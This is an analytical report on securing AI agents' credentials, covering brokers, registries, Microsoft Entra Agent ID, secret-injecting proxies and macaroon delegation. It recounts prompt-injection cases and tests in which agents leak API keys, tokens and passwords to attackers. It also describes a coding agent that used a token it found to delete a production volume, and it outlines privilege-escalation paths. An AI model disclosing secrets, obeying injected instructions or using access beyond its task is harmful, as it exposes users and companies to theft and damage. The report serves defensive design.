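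South acknowledged that it is also hard to foresee which permissions an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent often has an incomplete plan when a user grants it authority. The agent may discover which file or tool it needs only after seeing earlier results.

MCP's authorization rules recommend starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary. This works best when extra requests are rare and the person deciding can see exactly what the agent wants to do. At PocketOS, a request to change a staging password would probably have been routine, but a request to delete a production volume to fix a credential mismatch would have been strange enough that Crane would very likely have refused it.

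## The Credential Broker for Agents: a broker and a registry

The coding agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in a file and used it. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (2026), Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, proposes a design that keeps such tokens out of agents' reach. A broker keeps the long-lived keys. An agent that needs a service asks the broker for a credential that covers one task and expires within seconds or minutes.

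CB4A is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard. Hartman published it on 29 March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). No IETF group had taken it up by late August. Version 00 was due to expire on 30 September, and Hartman does not appear to have published a successor. In July, Sweeney (2026) proposed a related design in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*. Sweeney argues that no specification yet explains how to combine the existing mechanisms for agents.

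Hartman reports no tests of CB4A, so its speed figures are only targets. The draft is useful mainly because it assigns each step to a named component and lists what an attacker would gain by compromising that component.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Dana's agent has to post a weekly summary in Slack's #engineering channel, a task Hartman uses as an example.

The agent first has to prove its identity. CB4A relies on SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE checks which machine and process the request comes from, then gives the process a certificate or JWT containing a name such as `spiffe://example.com/agent/dana/session-42`. With this workload identity, the agent doesn't need a starting password that somebody might leave in a file. The identity lasts an hour by default, and the agent has to pass the checks again to get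 another. According to an IETF (2026) draft on authentication between agents, the identity document must also tie the name to a key or token the agent controls.

SPIRE can establish which program is calling, but not whether a malicious message has misled the model inside it.

The agent then signs and sends a request that names the service, the action, the channel, the scope, a lifetime of 60 seconds and the reason for the request. A policy service compares the request with the company's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It approves routine requests automatically, sends unusual ones to a person, and requires that person to confirm destructive ones with a security key or similar device. It can also refuse a request or narrow its scope. If the reviewer doesn't answer within five minutes, the request is refused by default.

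Hartman forbids the policy service from considering the agent's stated reason, because a misled agent could write a persuasive one. He concludes that manipulated reasons pose no remaining risk if implementers follow the draft. But the human reviewer does see the reason, and it could persuade them.

If the policy service approves, it sends a signed decision to a separate delivery service. The delivery service fetches the company's long-lived Slack credential from a vault and uses it to obtain a token with the approved scope and lifetime. It then erases its copy of the long-lived credential and gives the agent the token.

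CB4A uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a standard way to tie a token to a key, so that a copied token can't be used without the agent's private key. The agent creates a key pair and gives the public key to the delivery service, which binds it to the token. With each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short proof that covers the request's address and time. The receiving service checks that the proof matches the public key bound to the token. The agent can't use the private key to mint tokens.

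The agent can now post the summary. A log that neither service can alter records the request, the decision and the token. When the token expires, the agent has to ask for another.

### Why the deciding service holds no keys

The policy service has to process requests written by agents, and an attacker may control some of those agents. Hartman therefore gives the service no access to the vault, so an attacker who takes over the service finds no Slack credential to copy. The delivery service can reach the credentials but accepts only signed decisions, so an agent can't obtain a token by contacting it directly. OpenAI's package server lacked this separation, since it processed packages that agents chose and also held the signing key.

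### The registry sets the ceiling

CB4A depends on the information that a registry would contain, although it has no component by that name. The broker needs the identity of an agent's owner to send the agent's requests to the right reviewer. It also needs a statement of what the agent may do.

In the broker-registry pattern, the registry lists which agents exist, who answers for each one, and the most access each may receive (its ceiling). Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a commercial example of such a registry. The broker issues credentials for individual tasks within that ceiling. An agent must not be able to edit its own registry entry, because it could then raise its ceiling and obtain almost any credential, even from a broker that works correctly.

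Let *R* be the permissions an agent requests, *C* its ceiling, and *K* the permissions that the broker's rules allow for the current task. The broker may issue a token *t* only if *P(t)* ⊆ *R* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*. An entry for Dana's scheduling agent might look like this, with invented field names:

```
{
  "agent": "scheduling-agent",
  "owner": "dana",
  "status": "active",
  "ceiling": ["calendar.read", "calendar.create"],
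  "max_lifetime_minutes": 10
}
```

Dana asks the agent to find her a free hour. While reading her calendar, the agent opens a stranger's invitation that contains hidden instructions to delete Thursday's meetings, and it tries to follow them.

| Request | Broker's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar for five minutes | Issues a token | Within the ceiling and needed for the task |
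| Create a meeting | Asks Dana | Within the ceiling, but she asked only for a free hour |
| Delete Thursday's meetings | Refuses | Outside the ceiling |
| Read the calendar after Dana has retired the agent | Refuses | The registry entry is no longer active |

The broker can refuse the deletion without detecting that the invitation is malicious, because it only compares "calendar.delete" with the ceiling. The agent can't bypass this check by sending Dana a persuasive approval request, since she would have to change the registry first.

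The ceiling gives less protection against a misled agent that asks for something it is normally allowed to have. T. Devon Artis, a security engineer who makes a credential broker called AgentWrit, gives an example in *Stop Credentialing Your AI Agents Like It's 2019*, without discussing this problem. A customer-support model decides to look up the bills of customer 12345, and its application requests a token for that customer's data only. The broker rejects requests that exceed the application's ceiling.

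However, the model chooses the customer number. If a malicious message made the model choose another customer, the application would request a token for that customer. The broker would probably issue it, because a support application's ceiling normally has to cover every customer. To refuse, the broker would need independent evidence of which customer had started the conversation, such as that customer's login.

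### Short-lived agents and permanent entries

Artis's main argument is that agents running for only a few minutes need a broker, not permanent registry entries. If every copy of an agent had its own entry, a company that started 1,000 copies a day would create 365,000 entries a year. Someone would have to review each entry's permissions and remove entries no longer needed.

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) adds that with a broker, nobody has to foresee an agent's exact permissions. The broker can give each copy of an agent an identity and a token when it starts, then let both lapse when the task ends. In Artis's version, an agent can renew its token during a long task, but the new token can't have a wider scope. The broker also limits the number of renewals.

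Artis also counts the time that tokens stay valid but unused. He calculates 21,666 hours a day for 100 agents with 15-minute tokens, assuming that each agent completes 1,000 two-minute tasks a day. Only 720 such tasks fit in a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours, but that still supports his point.

Artis accepts that registries are useful for things that last, such as applications, owners and policies. His broker needs such a record too, to look up each application's ceiling. When an agent misbehaves, the company can use the registry to find out who is responsible, and can suspend one entry to make the broker refuse every copy of that agent. But a registry on its own doesn't narrow an agent's permissions to its current task. It is probably best to register each application or agent configuration once and let the broker handle the individual copies, which then need to appear only in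 the log.

### What agents reveal

An agent that receives a token from a broker still holds a credential that an attacker could steal. In March 2026, an attacker obtained a key from an agent at METR, the research group that also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A METR researcher was running agents on a rented cloud machine and controlling them through a web dashboard written largely by AI. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently disabled the check and left the dashboard open to the internet for several days.

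According to METR (2026), the attacker simply asked an agent to reveal the API key it used to call its AI model. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in model credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use a lot of computing power and often produce strange errors. It also received no bill, and the developer offered no way to set a spending limit on the key.

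The key worked only for publicly available models, and METR found no evidence that the attacker had reached anything more sensitive. But nothing limited how much the attacker could use those models. A short-lived token tied to the agent's key would have been much less useful away from the machine. However, the attacker had also added their own login key to the machine, so they could probably have kept making requests from there until METR shut it down. A spending limit outside the machine would have reduced the loss in either case.

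Okta, which sells identity management software, tested how readily agents disclose secrets. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes its experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through messaging apps. In one test, an agent had to fill in an inquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. It entered all its stored credentials in the email field, including passwords and a GitHub token, although nobody had asked for them.

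In another test, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the owner's account on the messaging app Telegram. They asked the agent to display an access token on the computer's screen, telling it that showing the token in the chat would be unsafe. The agent agreed. They then reset the agent to erase its memory of this and asked it to send a screenshot to the chat. The agent sent one that showed the token.

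The two results deserve different weight. The agent in the first test used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safeguards, so its result is weak evidence about leading models. The second test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model, but the attacker already controlled the channel the owner used to give orders, and the agent had little chance of detecting the impostor. Some agents refused, including one that would not supply code that would have exposed the credentials it held. In another test, an agent disclosed a token for a Gmail account and immediately warned its user to revoke it.

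Kirk and Daly don't report how often agents disclosed credentials, and newer models may disclose them less often. Kirk told IT Brew, in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, that attackers need to work "long and slow". But even rare disclosures are a reason to keep secrets away from agents, because an attacker needs to obtain a key only once.

### A limited token or a proxy

A proxy can attach the real secret to a request after the request leaves the agent's environment. The agent never receives the secret, so it can't reveal it. Hartman calls this the strongest form of isolation, but recommends short-lived tokens as the main method and proxies mainly for services that don't support tokens tied to a key.

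| | Short-lived token held by the agent | Proxy that attaches the secret |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief can copy from the agent | A working token, though with DPoP the thief also needs the agent's key | A placeholder, or a credential for using the proxy |
| How narrow the access can be | As narrow as the service's own tokens allow | As narrow as the rules the proxy can apply to each request |
| Added delay | One exchange with the broker per token | An extra stop on every call |
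| If the broker or proxy fails | The token works until it expires | The next call fails |
| Services it works with | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any service whose requests the proxy can handle |

When a service offers only coarse permissions, a proxy can restrict access more narrowly than a broker can. If Slack's tokens couldn't be limited to one channel, a broker could approve a message to #engineering but would have to issue a token that worked in other channels too. A proxy could read each request and reject messages to any other channel. At PocketOS, a proxy could have let the agent manage web domains while rejecting every "volumeDelete" request, whatever the hosting company's tokens permitted.

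Hartman's third option is for older services that support only long-lived credentials. The broker gives the real credential to the agent and schedules its revocation. This contradicts his claim that agents never hold such credentials, and if the revocation fails, the agent's copy keeps working. He advises against this option for new systems.

### Anthropic's vault and proxy

Anthropic uses the proxy approach in Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an earlier version kept credentials in the same container where Claude ran code. To steal them, an attacker only had to use a malicious message to persuade Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

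Anthropic moved the credentials to a vault outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where Claude runs code. When Claude uses an outside tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call, so neither Claude nor the software that runs it receives the credential. Anthropic also considered narrower tokens but decided against relying on them, because limiting a token's scope assumes that Claude can't do much harm with the access that remains. This assumption may fail as models improve.

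Some programs expect a password in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to them. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how the sandbox gives these programs a meaningless placeholder. When a request leaves the sandbox, Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real secret. OpenAI uses a similar method in its hosted sandboxes, but inserts the secret only in requests to approved destinations.

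Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code on the web, the company's online coding tool, combines a limited credential with a proxy to access code repositories. The agent's credential works only with the proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example to make sure that the agent is changing only the permitted branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. The agent could still put bad code on the permitted branch, but it couldn't take the token elsewhere.

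These are the company's own descriptions. Pluto Security, a security vendor that examined Managed Agents, also reports that vault credentials never enter the sandbox. It praises the design but warns that customers' agents have unrestricted internet access by default.

This default can undermine the vault. Under one setting, Anthropic inserts the secret into requests to any destination that the sandbox's network rules allow. If those rules allow the whole internet, a misled agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and Anthropic's system would replace it with the real secret on the way, giving the attacker a secret that the agent never saw. Customers who use the vault therefore need to restrict where each secret can be sent.

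OpenClaw now offers a similar proxy, which is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* explains that each protected secret must list the exact hosts that may receive it, and that the proxy won't send it anywhere else. If its user had put every credential in the protected store, the agent in Okta's pie-shop test would probably have had only placeholders to reveal. The proxy can't protect a password that a user types into the chat, or stop an approved host from including a secret in its reply, which the agent could then read.

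### Failure and delay

A broker that every agent depends on is a possible single point of failure. Hartman claims that the token method avoids this because agents call services directly, but that is true only for agents that already have valid tokens. The broker issues nothing if the policy service, the delivery service, the vault or the log is unavailable. With 60-second tokens, an outage in any of the four would end agents' access to outside services within about a minute.

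If each of these four components works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four will be working about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). Agents would be unable to get new tokens for the remaining 35 or so hours a year. Longer-lived tokens would let agents keep working through short outages, but would also give thieves more time to use stolen tokens.

Hartman accepts such outages deliberately, whereas METR's dashboard let everyone in when its login check failed. In an emergency, Hartman allows two people acting together to bypass the policy service, by default for 30 minutes, with a record and a review afterwards. If only the human approval system fails, automatic approvals continue. His approach is reasonable for a company that can tolerate interruptions, but less so for a hospital or a power network.

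He addresses delay mostly through design. He aims for automatic approval in less than ten milliseconds, and an agent contacts the broker once per token instead of once per call. Human approval is much slower. At Anthropic, the median wait for a session's first response fell by about 60% after the company moved Claude's controlling software out of the sandbox. The improvement came from starting sandboxes only when sessions needed them, so it doesn't measure the delay added by the credential proxy.

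### A captured broker

Hartman's draft begins with a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that passes companies' requests to many AI providers. Attackers added credential-stealing code to its published packages. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign took over 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. He uses the attack to argue for a broker, but LiteLLM itself had a broker's weakness, because it held the keys for many services in one place. Hugging Face's shared connector credential created a similar danger.

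Hartman rates capture of the delivery service as the most serious threat to CB4A. He requires the service to run with very limited network access and to erase each long-lived credential after use. He sees the credential's brief time in memory as the remaining risk, which seems too optimistic. An attacker who controlled the service might be able to request other credentials from the vault at any time, without waiting for an agent's request. The vault would need its own limits on what the service could fetch.

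An attacker who took over the policy service instead would find no long-lived credentials, but could sign approvals for any request. If they also controlled one agent, they could get tokens for many of the services in the vault. This comes close to free minting, although the company could stop it by removing the attacker and replacing the approval key. The delivery service could limit the damage by checking every approval against the registry's ceiling. But Hartman forbids the delivery service to make policy decisions, so an implementer would have to treat the ceiling as a fixed limit and not count checking it as a policy decision.

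Separating the services therefore makes some attacks harder, but the draft only partly answers this objection.

### Going around the broker

A broker also can't control a credential that an agent finds elsewhere. To address this, Hartman requires companies to keep agents away from the vault. He recommends using network rules to block agents from calling services directly, and comparing each service's log with the broker's to find calls made without the broker's tokens. He would also plant decoy credentials that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm.

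These measures could work well on servers that run only agents. Hartman acknowledges that they are weaker on shared development machines without isolation, where many coding agents work. A developer's files may contain old tokens that nobody has given to the broker. Before relying on the broker, the company would have to find and replace those tokens, as PocketOS would have had to do with its domain token.

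### Harm done with a valid token

Dana's agent could obtain a correct token for #engineering and use it to post confidential salaries. The broker would have checked the agent's identity, the channel and the action, but not the message. Hartman acknowledges that even a short-lived token can do significant damage. He recommends monitoring how agents use their tokens and stopping suspicious activity, but as an advanced feature rather than part of the basic design. He also wants companies to look for several agents combining individually harmless permissions. The draft largely leaves the objection unanswered because it doesn't specify how to distinguish a harmful message or change from a legitimate one.

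*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) puts a price on individual actions. Software outside the model uses each tool's declared properties to sort proposed actions into seven classes, such as reading, reversible changes, destructive changes and large payments. An agent therefore can't make a deletion seem harmless by describing it differently. For riskier actions, the software estimates a cautious price for the possible loss and subtracts it from a fixed budget. If the remaining budget is too small, the software substitutes a safer action, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out or turning a large refund into a draft for a person to approve.

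Chen tested this with three models on a live database and reports that a low budget prevented losses with all three. A low budget also blocks much of the agents' useful work, so its value depends on how many refusals a company will accept. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal.

The method would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since deleting a database volume is easy to classify as destructive. It would be less useful against disclosure. Chen limits reading with a separate budget, but reading a salary file has the same declared properties whether the agent then uses it to correct a payslip or posts the figures to the whole company.

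## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: a registry of agents in use

CB4A is still only a design, but companies can already buy a registry of agents. Many organisations use Microsoft Entra ID to manage logins for their staff and software, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Entra lists the agents and also issues their tokens, so it acts as a registry and does some of a broker's work.

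### An account without a credential

When a company registers an ordinary application, Entra creates a service principal, the account the application uses in the company's tenant (its part of Entra). The application signs in with its own secret or certificate. An agent identity is a special service principal, and Microsoft says it has no credentials of its own. It depends on a second object, the agent identity blueprint.

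| Term | What it is |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The account of one agent, with its own identifier and permissions |
| Agent identity blueprint | The template for one kind of agent, which holds the credential, creates the agent identities and obtains tokens for them |
| Sponsor | The person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the company still needs it |
| Owner | The person or program that manages the technical settings, including credentials |
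| Registry | The list in Microsoft Agent 365, a separate management product, where administrators find and manage agents |

Microsoft's example is a "Sales Assistant Agent" that a company deploys for five sales teams. Each deployment gets an agent identity, and all five share a blueprint, so an administrator can set a rule for all of them or disable them together.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about credentials. On its page about blueprints, Microsoft writes that each agent has its own "identity, credentials, and permissions", but also places the credentials on the blueprint. The security company Compass Security (2026) tested the system and could not add a credential directly to an agent identity, so an individual agent identity apparently can't have one.

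Unlike an ordinary application account, an agent identity must have a sponsor when it is created and can receive tokens only in the tenant where it was created. Microsoft also blocks some powerful roles and permissions for agents.

### From a blueprint to the first token

Suppose Dana's company builds its own scheduling agent and wants it to read a shared calendar of meeting rooms.

1. A developer creates a blueprint and names a sponsor. The developer automatically becomes an owner.
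2. The developer gives the blueprint a credential. Microsoft recommends a managed identity, which leaves no secret to store but works only for code running on Microsoft's cloud.
3. Entra adds a blueprint principal, the blueprint's account in the company's tenant. The setup wizard does this automatically, but a developer who uses the programming interface has to request it.
4. The blueprint creates an agent identity for the scheduling agent, again with a sponsor.
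5. An administrator approves permission to read the calendar, either for this agent or for every agent that inherits permissions from the blueprint.

The agent now needs a token, which takes two requests. In the first, the blueprint presents its credential to Entra and names the scheduling agent, and Entra returns an exchange token. In the second, the agent identity presents the exchange token and names the calendar service. Entra checks that the exchange token came from the agent's own blueprint, then issues an access token for the calendar. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* specifies that a blueprint can do this only for its own agent identities, and that each agent identity belongs to only one blueprint.

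In this case the agent acts as itself. The token's subject is the agent, and an administrator decided what it may do.

The agent needs more than the blueprint's credential to read Dana's private calendar, because it has to act for her. Dana signs in to an application, which sends the blueprint a token that identifies her. The agent identity presents this token together with the exchange token. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains that Entra checks whether Dana's token was meant for this blueprint and whether the exchange token identifies this agent. This is delegation, because the resulting token has Dana as its subject and the agent as the acting party.

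However, the agent can't ask Dana for permission through the usual consent screen. An administrator has to approve its permissions in advance, through the blueprint. Dana still has to sign in, but she may have no say in how much of her account the agent can use.

An agent can also have its own user account for systems that accept only users. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* describes how the agent obtains tokens for that account. The agent impersonates its own user account, not a human employee.

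### Where the minting power lies

Entra holds the signing key, so neither an agent identity nor a blueprint can create its own token. But a blueprint can obtain a token for any of its agents, and it can create more agents.

Entra gives every blueprint principal permission to create agent identities, and Microsoft states that administrators can't revoke this permission. To stop a blueprint from creating agents, administrators have to disable the blueprint or remove it from the tenant. Compass Security found the permission in the blueprint principal's tokens even when the administration pages did not show it.

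A new agent identity can have permissions from the start. If its blueprint allows inheritance, an administrator can approve a permission once for every current and future agent of that blueprint. The blueprint can create agent identities, but it can't give them permissions that no administrator has approved. Inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity itself, so a reviewer who checks only that entry may think the agent has none.

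Several kinds of people can create agent identities too:

- Administrators and developers with certain roles can create them directly.
- A blueprint's owners can create them from that blueprint without any such role.
- Employees who build agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, cause it to create identities for them.
- Employees who approve another company's agent can add its blueprint to the tenant, and that blueprint can then create identities.

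A company can also change one setting to let every user create blueprints, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* by Entra Diff, a tracker that summarises changes to Microsoft's documentation.

Microsoft limits outside platforms that create agent identities without a user to 250 per blueprint, but exempts its own platforms. The limit would keep those outside platforms from giving every short-lived copy of an agent its own identity. A company that started 1,000 copies a day would reach the limit in about six hours. The limit does little to stop a thief, who might need only one new identity.

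An AI agent can also be given the power to create agent identities. Microsoft offers a guided setup in which an AI coding agent walks a developer through creating a blueprint, configuring its credential and creating agent identities. The developer needs a suitable role, and the coding agent presumably acts with the developer's permissions. A malicious instruction in a file could then lead it to add an identity or credential the developer didn't want. It would be safer for the agent to prepare the changes and for a person to check and run them.

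### A stolen blueprint credential

A blueprint's credential is much more valuable to a thief than one agent's access token, which works on one service until it expires. In Compass Security's two demonstrations, the agent's token lasted about ten and twenty minutes.

| | One agent's access token | The blueprint's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the thief can use | One agent's | Any of the blueprint's agents, including new ones |
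| Which services | The one named in the token | All those the agents may use |
| For how long | Until the token expires | Until the credential expires or someone removes it or disables the blueprint |
| Acting for a user | Only if the token already names one | Only with that user's token as well |

A thief with the blueprint's credential can use every permission that any of the blueprint's agents can use as itself, plus any that a new agent would inherit. Suppose four of the five sales agents can only read customer records, while the fifth can also change prices. A token stolen from one of the four would not let the thief change prices, but the blueprint's credential would.

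Every running agent needs that credential, or access to a program that has it, to obtain tokens. If all five deployments keep a copy of the same secret, an intruder who breaks into the least protected one can act as the other four. An agent identity is therefore not safe merely because it has no credential of its own.

Microsoft advises against secrets in production and prefers managed identities, but an intruder who can run code on the agent's machine could probably still request tokens there. Microsoft also offers a container that runs beside the agent and obtains tokens for it. This can keep the credential out of the agent's process, but a misled agent could still request a token from the container. A company can further reduce the damage by putting agents with very different permissions under separate blueprints.

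Disabling one agent identity after such a theft would leave the others exposed. The company has to replace the credential, then look for any identities or credentials the thief may have added. Disabling the whole blueprint is quicker, but also stops its legitimate agents.

Compass Security showed that an attacker who takes over a blueprint owner's account can act as one of the blueprint's agents by adding a new secret instead of stealing an existing one. In the test, that agent had permission to assign roles, and the testers used it to make the owner's account a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the tenant. Microsoft says adding a secret requires the Agent ID Administrator role, but owners could do it in these tests. Since a blueprint's creator automatically becomes an owner, the restriction may give little protection.

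Microsoft does not allow an agent to be a Global Administrator, but this agent was able to appoint one. Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass classed as dangerous. The research took about two weeks, and Microsoft may have changed some of this since.

A supplier can keep one blueprint and its credential in its own tenant and offer the agent to many customers. Someone who stole the credential could act in every customer tenant that had approved the blueprint, within the permissions approved there. An attacker could also publish a blueprint and persuade an administrator elsewhere to approve it, as Compass demonstrated between two tenants.

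### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents. On 24 February 2026, Silverfort, which sells identity security software, found that the role also gave power over accounts unrelated to agents. Its *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how someone with only this role could become an owner of any service principal in the tenant, add a credential to it and sign in as that account.

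The role let its holder change the owner of an account outside its scope, and owners can add credentials. It did not directly let the holder add a credential to such an account. In the demonstration, a test user took over an ordinary service principal that had the Global Administrator role.

Adding a credential to an account amounts to taking its identity, because Entra recognises an account only by its credentials. An account can have several, and any one of them is enough to sign in. Whoever has the new credential receives tokens in the account's name, with all its permissions. The old credential still works, so the program that normally uses the account keeps running and its operators may not notice anything. Removing the attacker's role afterwards would not help unless someone also removed the credential.

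Silverfort thinks the error arose because agent identities are built on service principals. A check that should have covered only agents apparently applied to service principals in general. The role could not take ownership of application objects, the definitions from which Entra creates ordinary application accounts.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March. By 4 April the researchers could no longer reproduce it, and on 9 April Microsoft confirmed that the fix had reached every customer. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents. Microsoft also agreed to correct the administration pages, which did not mark the role as privileged.

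These details come from Silverfort, which has a commercial interest in such findings, but Microsoft's confirmation and bug bounty make the central claim credible. Silverfort reports no real attacks that used the flaw. The fix was fairly narrow. In tests published in June, Compass Security found that an Agent ID Administrator could still add credentials to blueprints, which is part of the job. Anyone with the role can therefore still act as the company's agents, some of which may be powerful.

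### Naming a sponsor

After an agent is created, a company can use Entra to track its sponsor, the person responsible for it. If the sponsor leaves, Entra transfers the responsibility to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This prevents the agent from being left with nobody responsible for it, although the manager may know nothing about the agent.

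Sponsors have deliberately limited powers. They can disable an agent, delete it in a way that others can reverse, or change its sponsors. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) shows that Microsoft corrected its documentation in September to say that sponsors can't switch an agent back on. An owner or administrator has to do that. This division is sensible because a sponsor who suspects a problem can stop the agent at once, and someone with technical knowledge decides whether it is safe to restart.

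A name in the sponsor field does not prove that the person agreed to be the sponsor. When Compass Security simulated an attack on another company's tenant, the testers needed only a valid username from that tenant to fill in the sponsor of their new agent. The registry would then have listed an employee who might never have heard of the agent. The field would be much better evidence of responsibility if sponsors had to confirm their role before an agent became active.

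### Limiting, disabling and retiring agents

Administrators can give an agent access that expires unless the sponsor requests an extension and someone approves it. They can also use Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for when to issue tokens, to block some or all agents.

These rules do not apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create agent identities. Rules aimed at agent identities also don't cover an agent acting for a user, because the user is the subject of that token, according to Entra Diff. If Dana's company blocked every agent identity this way, her scheduling agent could still read her private calendar while acting for her. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a separate rule that would stop this.

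An administrator can disable one agent, every agent of a blueprint, or all agents in the tenant. Microsoft is also previewing a policy that retires inactive agents automatically. Entra Diff reports that the policy warns owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This is useful for forgotten agents, but slow for an agent created for a ten-minute job.

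Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether deleting a blueprint also deletes its agents' user accounts. In its instructions for creating blueprints, Microsoft says that deletion removes both the agents and their user accounts. In its FAQ, Microsoft says the user accounts remain and administrators have to delete them by hand, although nobody can sign in with them.

### Microsoft's claims and the evidence of use

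Microsoft promises more in its announcements than in its documentation. When it expanded the preview, it wrote that Entra Agent ID "gives you a complete inventory of your agent fleet". But Microsoft acknowledges that agents made in earlier versions of Copilot Studio and another Microsoft tool may be ordinary service principals. It began moving Copilot Studio agents to the new system automatically in September. Blueprints created through the API are missing from the Agent 365 registry until someone adds them in a separate step.

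Microsoft claimed in another announcement that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents", but says in its documentation only that doing so prevents them from authenticating. An existing token might still work until it expires, and disabling an account doesn't necessarily stop a program that is already running.

Microsoft sells a separate product that looks for unmanaged AI use in network traffic. Techzine's *Microsoft secures AI agents with Defender, Entra, and Purview* gave the product's release date as 31 March 2026. The product could help a company find AI tools missing from the registry, but someone would still have to establish what each tool does and who is responsible for it.

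The best independent evidence of use comes from Silverfort's customers. Just over half of their tenants had agent identities in early 2026, and almost half of those had more than 100. About 99% had at least one privileged service principal, though few yet used the Agent ID Administrator role. One vendor's customers may not be typical. Microsoft's own products also create agent identities automatically, so the figures don't show how many companies chose to manage agents this way. They also don't show whether doing so prevented any harm.

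### Agents and actions outside the registry

Like the broker in CB4A, Entra controls whether an agent can get a token for a service but doesn't check what the agent then does with it. The service would have to refuse a harmful change, or somebody would have to notice it.

The registry also can't control credentials that other companies accept. Even if PocketOS had registered its coding agent and given it no permissions, Railway would have accepted the token the agent found without checking with Entra.

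An agent that works through an employee's own login is even harder to find. If Dana signs in and lets an agent use her browser, the agent's activity appears in Entra under Dana's account. The agent has no sponsor and no identity of its own to disable, and it can probably do whatever Dana can do in the services she has open. The company could disable Dana's account, but that would stop her work too.

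Stricter control of registered agents can make this worse. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities across a tenant may lead teams to use less transparent accounts. Slow registration could have the same effect, since an employee can give an agent a password in seconds.

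## Delegation between agents: who may make the narrower token

A registry such as Entra can give each registered agent its own identity and tokens. Agents also delegate work to one another, often to helpers that run for only a few seconds, which also need access. Suppose Dana's scheduling agent is planning an off-site meeting, and its token lets it read and edit every file in a planning folder. It asks a second agent to summarise one file, `venues.txt`, which the helper only needs to read.

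The lead agent could share its own token with the helper, ask the issuer to mint a narrower one, or derive a narrower one itself. An ordinary JWT does not let its holder do the last of these. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compares the three arrangements for groups of agents.

| | Share the token | Ask the issuer | Derive a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the helper can do | Everything the lead agent can | What the issuer grants | What the lead agent leaves in |
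| Who decides how narrow it is | Nobody | The issuer | The lead agent |
| Calls to the issuer per handover | None | One | None |
| When the issuer learns of the helper | Never | Before the helper starts | When the helper uses the token, if at all |

The lead agent could also read the file itself and paste the text into the helper's instructions. For one short file this is probably best, because the helper then needs no token. It works less well if the helper must search hundreds of files or change some of them, since every request would have to go through the lead agent.

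### A token that only gets narrower

Macaroons are the best-known tokens that a holder can narrow. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed them for cloud services and described them in *Macaroons*. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from the string.

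The file server chooses a secret root key *K* and mints a macaroon for the lead agent with the identifier "offsite-81", which the server links to the planning folder. The lead agent then adds two caveats for the helper:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "offsite-81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "file = venues.txt")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
```

Each result is the key for the next line. The lead agent gives the helper the identifier, both caveats and *s2*, but keeps *s0* and *s1* to itself. When the helper asks for the file, the server starts from *K*, repeats the three calculations and compares the last result with *s2*. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

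Suppose the helper deletes "operation = read" from the list so that it can edit the file. The server now calculates *s1*, which does not match the *s2* in the token. To pass the check, the helper would need to supply *s1*, which it cannot calculate from *s2*. Changing the file name fails for the same reason.

The helper can add its own caveats, because *s2* works as the key for another step. It could even add "operation = edit", but the new token would permit nothing, because the server requires every caveat to hold at once and no request is both a read and an edit. If *A(c)* is the set of actions that satisfy caveat *c*, adding *c* to token *t* gives a token *t′* with *P(t′)* = *P(t)* ∩ *A(c)*, which is never larger than *P(t)*.

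A caveat can also require proof from another service. The lead agent could require Dana's approval for the task and name the service that records her approvals. The helper would then have to fetch a short-lived proof from that service and send it with the macaroon. The file server can check the proof without a direct relationship with the approval service. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation.

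### Why deriving a token is not free minting

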